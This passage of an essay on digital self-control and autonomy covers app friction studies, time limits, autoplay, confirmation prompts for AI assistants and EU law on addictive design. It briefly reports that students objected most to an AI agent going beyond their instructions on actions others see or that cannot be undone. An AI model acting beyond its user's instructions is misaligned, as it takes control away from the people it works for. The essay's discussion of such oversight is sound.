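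The two views differ about what she would have to prove. If the implant was part of her mind, removing it was an infringement even if she had felt fine afterwards. That could help people who can't easily demonstrate psychological harm. It would also cover someone who feels no different after a company shuts down their notes app, provided the app was integrated closely enough. Courts would therefore still need to tell serious infringements from trivial ones, most obviously by asking how much the person has lost.

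People can lose a lot even if no one takes their devices away. In *Relational equality for extended minds*, Matilda Carter (2025) gives the example of the phone maker LG, which announced in April 2025 that it was ending software updates for all its models. She argues that everyone has an interest in surroundings that support their thinking as they pursue things they value, even if no device is ever part of a mind. People whose devices are parts of their minds would also have an interest in keeping the contents ones they can accept as their own.

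Companies can't promise to leave their apps unchanged. Clowes and colleagues point out that refusing an update may stop an app from working or leave it open to attack. They also describe a company that develops an app to help people with Alzheimer's disease remember their lives, and whose testers come to depend on it. The company then redesigns the app to run on many more devices, which might help millions, but it can't afford to maintain the original version too. Someone who looks only at the total benefit would probably tell the company to go ahead, while someone who thinks each tester has a right to keep their memory intact would tell it to stop.

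Both answers largely overlook how the testers came to depend on the app. The company invited them to rely on it and knew they would find it hard to learn a new one. It therefore owes them more than it owes someone who downloaded the finished product. For example, it owes them help moving their memories to the new version before the old one stops working.

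## How design and law can keep felt and actual control together

The people who tested the memory app needed it to work without effort, but for someone watching videos in bed at midnight, the lack of effort is part of the problem. Quick, predictable responses make people feel in control of an app, and usually do help them control it, but they also remove moments when someone might have stopped. Designers can restore some of those moments by adding pauses and prompts, although these are annoying and people can turn most of them off.

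A pause before an app opens also delays people who meant to open it. In a hypothetical case, someone opens an app 60 times a day and waits five seconds each time, or five minutes in total. If ten of those openings are absent-minded, and the pause prevents half of them from turning into three minutes of scrolling, it saves fifteen minutes. If only two are absent-minded, it saves three minutes, which is less than the time spent waiting. This is a good reason to let people choose which apps to slow down.

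### Pausing before an app opens

One Sec, an app for people who want to use their phones less, responds to every attempt to open a particular app by showing a message, making the user wait and offering the chance to cancel. Peña--Albert, Ingram and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, describe One Sec as effective over six weeks, but add that users tend to resist this much friction. Norman and Shallice's model would predict the benefit, since a pause gives attention time to hold back a routine triggered by the sight of the phone.

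A pause at the start might not have helped the woman who wanted the weather forecast, because she had a good reason to pick up her phone and only forgot it afterwards. An app could instead ask why she had picked up her phone, then show her the word "weather" if she was still on it five minutes later. That would protect her actual control at the point where she lost it. But most people, if asked thirty times a day, would soon type anything to dismiss the question.

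Detox, an iPhone app with a similar purpose to One Sec, prompts users only once a day. From 4 a.m., it blocks the apps a user has chosen to monitor until they pick a goal for the day, such as "Work", "Study" or "Chill". Their choice doesn't change any settings, so someone who picks "Work" can still scroll all morning. Picking a goal may make people think about their day, but the app gives them no extra way to act on what they decide.

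### Limits that people set for themselves

A time limit deals with the forgetting that happens after someone opens an app. Reminders alone don't seem to achieve much. In *Designing for Digital Wellbeing on a Smartphone*, Purohit, Barev and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of participants ignored a reminder that they had reached their limit. In another study they cite, phones vibrated once people exceeded a daily limit on Facebook. People used Facebook less, but they disliked the vibrations and returned to their old habits when the vibrations stopped.

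Detox blocks apps instead of just reminding people. A user might set it to block an app for one minute after five minutes of continuous use. But of the 472 people who were completing the daily question when Peña--Albert and colleagues began their study, 252 had turned the limits off or set them too high to have any effect.

The study tested whether a prompt could bring these 252 people back. Detox randomly chose 138 of them and suggested a new limit of ten minutes followed by a one-minute block, which 63 people (46%) accepted. The other 114 saw no prompt. The percentages below are the share of people in each group who reached their limit on an average day.

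| Group | Week before | Week after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the new limit (63 people) | 29.7% | 58.5% | +28.8 |
| Declined it (75 people) | 26.9% | 17.9% | −9.0 |
| Saw no prompt (114 people) | 38.8% | 31.3% | −7.5 |

Peña--Albert and colleagues report a 36.3-point difference between people who accepted the prompt and those who saw none, which probably exaggerates the prompt's effect. People were randomly assigned to see the prompt but chose whether to accept it, and those who accepted had already been setting limits about 22% shorter than those who declined. A fairer comparison includes everyone who saw the prompt. Their combined figure rose from about 28% to 36%, roughly 16 points better than the group without a prompt. Even among those who accepted, the effect had disappeared after about a month.

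Reaching a limit also means only that someone used an app for ten minutes without a break and then had to wait a minute, not that they used their phone less. A person who learned to stop after nine minutes would never reach the limit, so the study would count their success as a loss of interest. Oddly, many people reached a limit in the week before the prompt, even though the study was supposed to include only people whose limits had no effect. The study is good evidence that people will restart a limit when an app suggests it, but it doesn't show that the limit gives them more control over their time.

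People's answers about their screen time or regret over scrolling did not predict who would accept. Peña--Albert and colleagues therefore suggest that apps should watch what users do and send prompts to those who seem ready for them, which might spare others some annoyance. But people answered the survey when they installed the app, and some may have changed their minds since. Someone who turns a limit off may be giving in to a habit or may have found that they don't need the limit. Asking them then would be a better way to find out than relying on an old survey or their settings.

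### Removing autoplay

People have to put up with a time limit interrupting them every day, whereas an app without autoplay doesn't need to interrupt them because each video ends. The YouTube and TikTok studies suggest that removing autoplay would make people feel more in control, but they don't suggest it would help people stop when they meant to.

Some people have good reasons to want autoplay. Someone kneading dough, for example, can't tap the screen to start the next part of a lesson. An app could leave autoplay off until the user turns it on, and turn it off again at the end of the session. This would take the cook a second or two and give everyone else a natural place to stop.

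### Checking before an assistant acts

AI assistants raise a different problem, because the user may give one short instruction and see nothing until the job is done. Didion and colleagues recommend that systems encourage users to reflect on what they are doing and decide whether they are responsible for it, since people's immediate feeling of agency may not match their later judgement. Their experiments didn't include such a prompt, so the proposal still needs testing.

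The usefulness of a confirmation prompt would depend largely on the information it contains. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to "tell everyone the meeting has moved". A prompt that reads only "Are you sure?" would not help the manager notice a problem with the instruction. If it reads "This will go to 212 people, including 40 clients," the manager may realise that "everyone" includes more people than they intended, and can correct the instruction.

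A prompt that gives users no real control could even do harm. Didion and colleagues mention that gamblers place higher bets when they start the bet themselves, though this doesn't improve their odds. An extra click might similarly make a manager feel more in control of an assistant without giving them any more control, and it would give the assistant's maker someone to blame. People also stop reading prompts that appear too often. It would be sensible to save them for actions that users can't undo or that other people will see. The students who tried an AI agent objected most to its going beyond their instructions in these cases.

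### Building a reminder with the user

People may accept a prompt more readily if they helped to make it. Purohit and colleagues tested this with ten graduate students who used Instagram for at least ten minutes a day. Each spent about an hour and a half with a researcher, using the Shortcuts app on their iPhone to build a reminder. It worked as follows:

1. The student opens Instagram.
2. The phone looks up how many times they have opened it so far and adds one.
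3. It saves the new number.
4. It shows a notification with the number, in words the student has chosen.

For the first week, the phones just recorded when the students opened and closed Instagram. In the second week, with the reminders on, the students opened Instagram reliably less often and spent less time on it. They gave the reminder about 75 out of 100 for usability. One said, "I now leave Instagram directly when I open it unnecessarily." An earlier reminder, which told people every minute how long they had been using Instagram, had reduced the time they spent on it but not how often they opened it.

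The study had ten participants, lasted two weeks and had no control group, so it is only weak evidence that the reminder worked. The students knew that their phones were recording them, and any of them might have had a busier second week. Purohit and colleagues also report that building the reminder together increased the students' sense of agency. But they measured it only once, at the end, so the above-midpoint average on a seven-point scale doesn't show an increase. No one used a ready-made reminder for comparison, so the ratings also can't show what difference it made for the students to build their own.

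The students may also have been rating their control over the reminder they had just built rather than over Instagram. People tend to value things they have put together themselves, even mediocre ones. Still, building the reminder gave them some real control, because they could see each of its instructions and knew how to change or delete it. Several said the reminder made them feel guilty, and one called guilt "the most powerful emotion in this case". Purohit and colleagues suggest letting people choose between messages such as "You have saved 2 minutes today" and "You have lost 3 minutes today".

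### Detecting absent-minded use

All of these measures interrupt people at fixed points, whether or not they are paying attention. Madary proposes that researchers look for signs that people are using a phone without supervising their own actions. These signs might include the type of app, session length, fine finger movements, gaze, or electrical brain activity. If some of them reliably matched people's own reports, an app could tell users when they were probably under an illusion of agency and encourage them to think about what they were doing. Parents could set the app to suspend a child's device.

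Such an app would have to keep a close record of its users' behavior. A company could use that record to find when someone is least likely to think before buying, and so exploit people like Ella, who subscribed to a yoga magazine from her sofa. Keeping the data on the phone and deleting it quickly would reduce this risk. But many people already avoid digital well-being apps over privacy worries, and they would probably be more reluctant to let one track their eyes. The students' reminder needed only a count and the times Instagram opened and closed.

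False alarms would be another difficulty. Suppose 10 out of every 100 sessions are absent-minded, and the detector catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. Then 9 of its 17 alerts would go to people who were scrolling on purpose, and they would soon learn to ignore all of them. For a child, a shutdown at a fixed time agreed with a parent seems fairer than one triggered by software guessing that the child isn't in control, since the child would at least know when to expect it.

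A detector might be useful in research, where a few volunteers could agree to the monitoring. For everyday use, it is simpler to ask people what they want and have the phone save the answer.

### What European law protects

Companies that earn more when people spend longer in their apps have little reason to adopt most of these measures voluntarily. European Union law already restricts some designs that work against users, and it may soon become stricter.

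The oldest of the relevant laws, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, forbids companies to mislead or pressure consumers into "transactional decisions", such as purchases, that they wouldn't otherwise have made. Autonomy is one of its core values, though legal scholars have struggled to define it in this context. The directive applies most easily to hidden advertising. The recipe app that covertly promoted a fish shop may have broken it, even though its readers probably felt completely in control. The directive therefore protects autonomy in the sense of freedom from manipulation, partly by making sure people know when someone is selling them something.

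A legal test that considers one decision at a time is harder to apply to an influence that builds up slowly. Each prompt from a health app could pass the test, while the combined effect of a year of prompts goes unexamined. Sax (2021), in *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*, argues that ethicists should look at the app's continuing relationship with its users.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to naming autonomy. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. However, the article covers only online platforms, such as social networks, and excludes practices already covered by the 2005 directive or data protection law (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). A step counter that shows only its maker's own content isn't an online platform,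 so Article 25 doesn't cover it. The European Commission is examining addictive features in proceedings against Snapchat (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

The AI Act also protects people from manipulation by AI systems, but its ban is narrow. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The chatbot that steered people towards sponsored books would probably escape the ban, because choosing the wrong e-book does little harm.

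None of these laws requires that users feel in control, which is good because a company could meet such a requirement by adding buttons that do nothing.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). The Act would replace the 2005 directive and extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every company that deals with consumers online. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread violations. The European Parliament and national governments haven't yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only a year after the Act entered into force.

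The proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed shortly before it, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks. It would apply even if a company hadn't designed a feature to have this effect but could reasonably have foreseen it, so nobody would have to prove an intention to manipulate.

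The proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says this clarifies how lawyers have come to interpret the existing directive. The law can therefore protect someone who spends time but no money on an app. By this definition, the woman who forgot the weather made a legally relevant decision whenever she stayed on her phone, although Madary might doubt that she was deciding anything.

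An off switch protects actual control only for people who use it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that relying on off switches leaves too much work to users. The Commission considered but rejected turning these features off by default, partly because doing so might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet in its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to be able to opt in instead. That figure leaves out respondents who opposed action, so it doesn't show what most Europeans want. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that frustrate people until politicians weaken the rules.

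The experience with Detox partly supports this objection, since more than half of its regular users had stopped using limits they had set. But turning autoplay off is easier than living with a time limit. If the app respects the choice, someone who makes it once at a calm moment doesn't have to resist autoplay again on later evenings. Other parts of the proposal would help by forbidding companies to keep pressing people to reverse their decisions or to design interfaces that undermine the new rules.

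Even so, having these features off by default would be better for autonomy. People who wanted autoplay could turn it on, and the company would know they had chosen it. When it is on from the start, nobody can tell users who like it from users who have never opened the settings. The Commission's worry about consumers' experience is a weak objection, since anyone who missed the feature could turn it back on within seconds. Its worry about business models is more realistic, but this worry suggests that some companies depend on people not making the choice.

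That dependence also limits what rules about particular features can achieve. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that addictive designs predictably result from business models based on engagement. A company barred from using autoplay may look for another way to keep people watching. The proposal would let the Commission update the rules on manipulative and addictive design without a new law each time. This should help it keep up, though it would still be reacting to what companies had already built.

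### Redesigning a bedtime reminder

Suppose Leila gets up at six and wants to stop watching videos at eleven, so she sets the bedtime reminder in her video app. At eleven, a card reading "Time for a break?" covers the screen, with a large button marked "Keep watching" and a small cross in the corner. She taps the button, and when the video ends, another one starts.

Leila feels in control, because the button does what it says. She has little actual control over when she goes to bed, since a single tap cancels her plan and the app then carries on as if she had never made one. The goal is her own, but the size of the button favours the company's. A better version might work like this:

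| When | What the app does | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| One afternoon | It asks when she wants to stop, on which nights, and why, in her own words. | Autonomy, because she decides when she isn't tired or in the middle of a video |
| 10:50 | A small note tells her that it will soon be eleven and that this video ends at 10:57. | Felt control, because nothing takes her by surprise |
| 11:00 | No new video starts. She sees her own reason and two equal buttons, "Stop" and "More". If she taps "More", it asks for how long. | Actual control, because stopping takes no effort and carrying on has an end |
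| Once a month, in the daytime | It shows how often she stopped on time and asks whether to keep, change or delete the reminder. | Autonomy over time, because her goals may change |

The app shouldn't show mattress advertisements beside the reminder or use her bedtime to choose videos that are harder to stop watching. It also shouldn't scold her, because she may have been right to stay up until one, for example to watch a friend's concert. A monthly total is less likely to make her feel guilty than a message every night.

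Some people would want something stricter. Leila could choose in the afternoon to have the app lock at eleven and take ten minutes to unlock. She would probably feel less in control at eleven, but she might get to bed on time more often, which is what she wanted when she set the lock. The app should lock only for people who have asked it to, and they should be able to cancel the lock the next day.

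The company could test the two reminders using the measure of actual control described earlier. Leila would name two bedtimes that suit her equally well, such as 10:45 and 11:15, and the app would pick one at random each evening. Suppose that with the old reminder she stops at 11:40 on average on nights with the earlier bedtime and at 11:45 on nights with the later one. Her stopping time moves five minutes out of a possible thirty, a score of about 0.17. If she stops at 10:55 and 11:20 with the new reminder, the score is 25/30, or about 0.83. As in the experiment with two feeds, the company should also ask how much in control she felt and whether she was glad she stopped.
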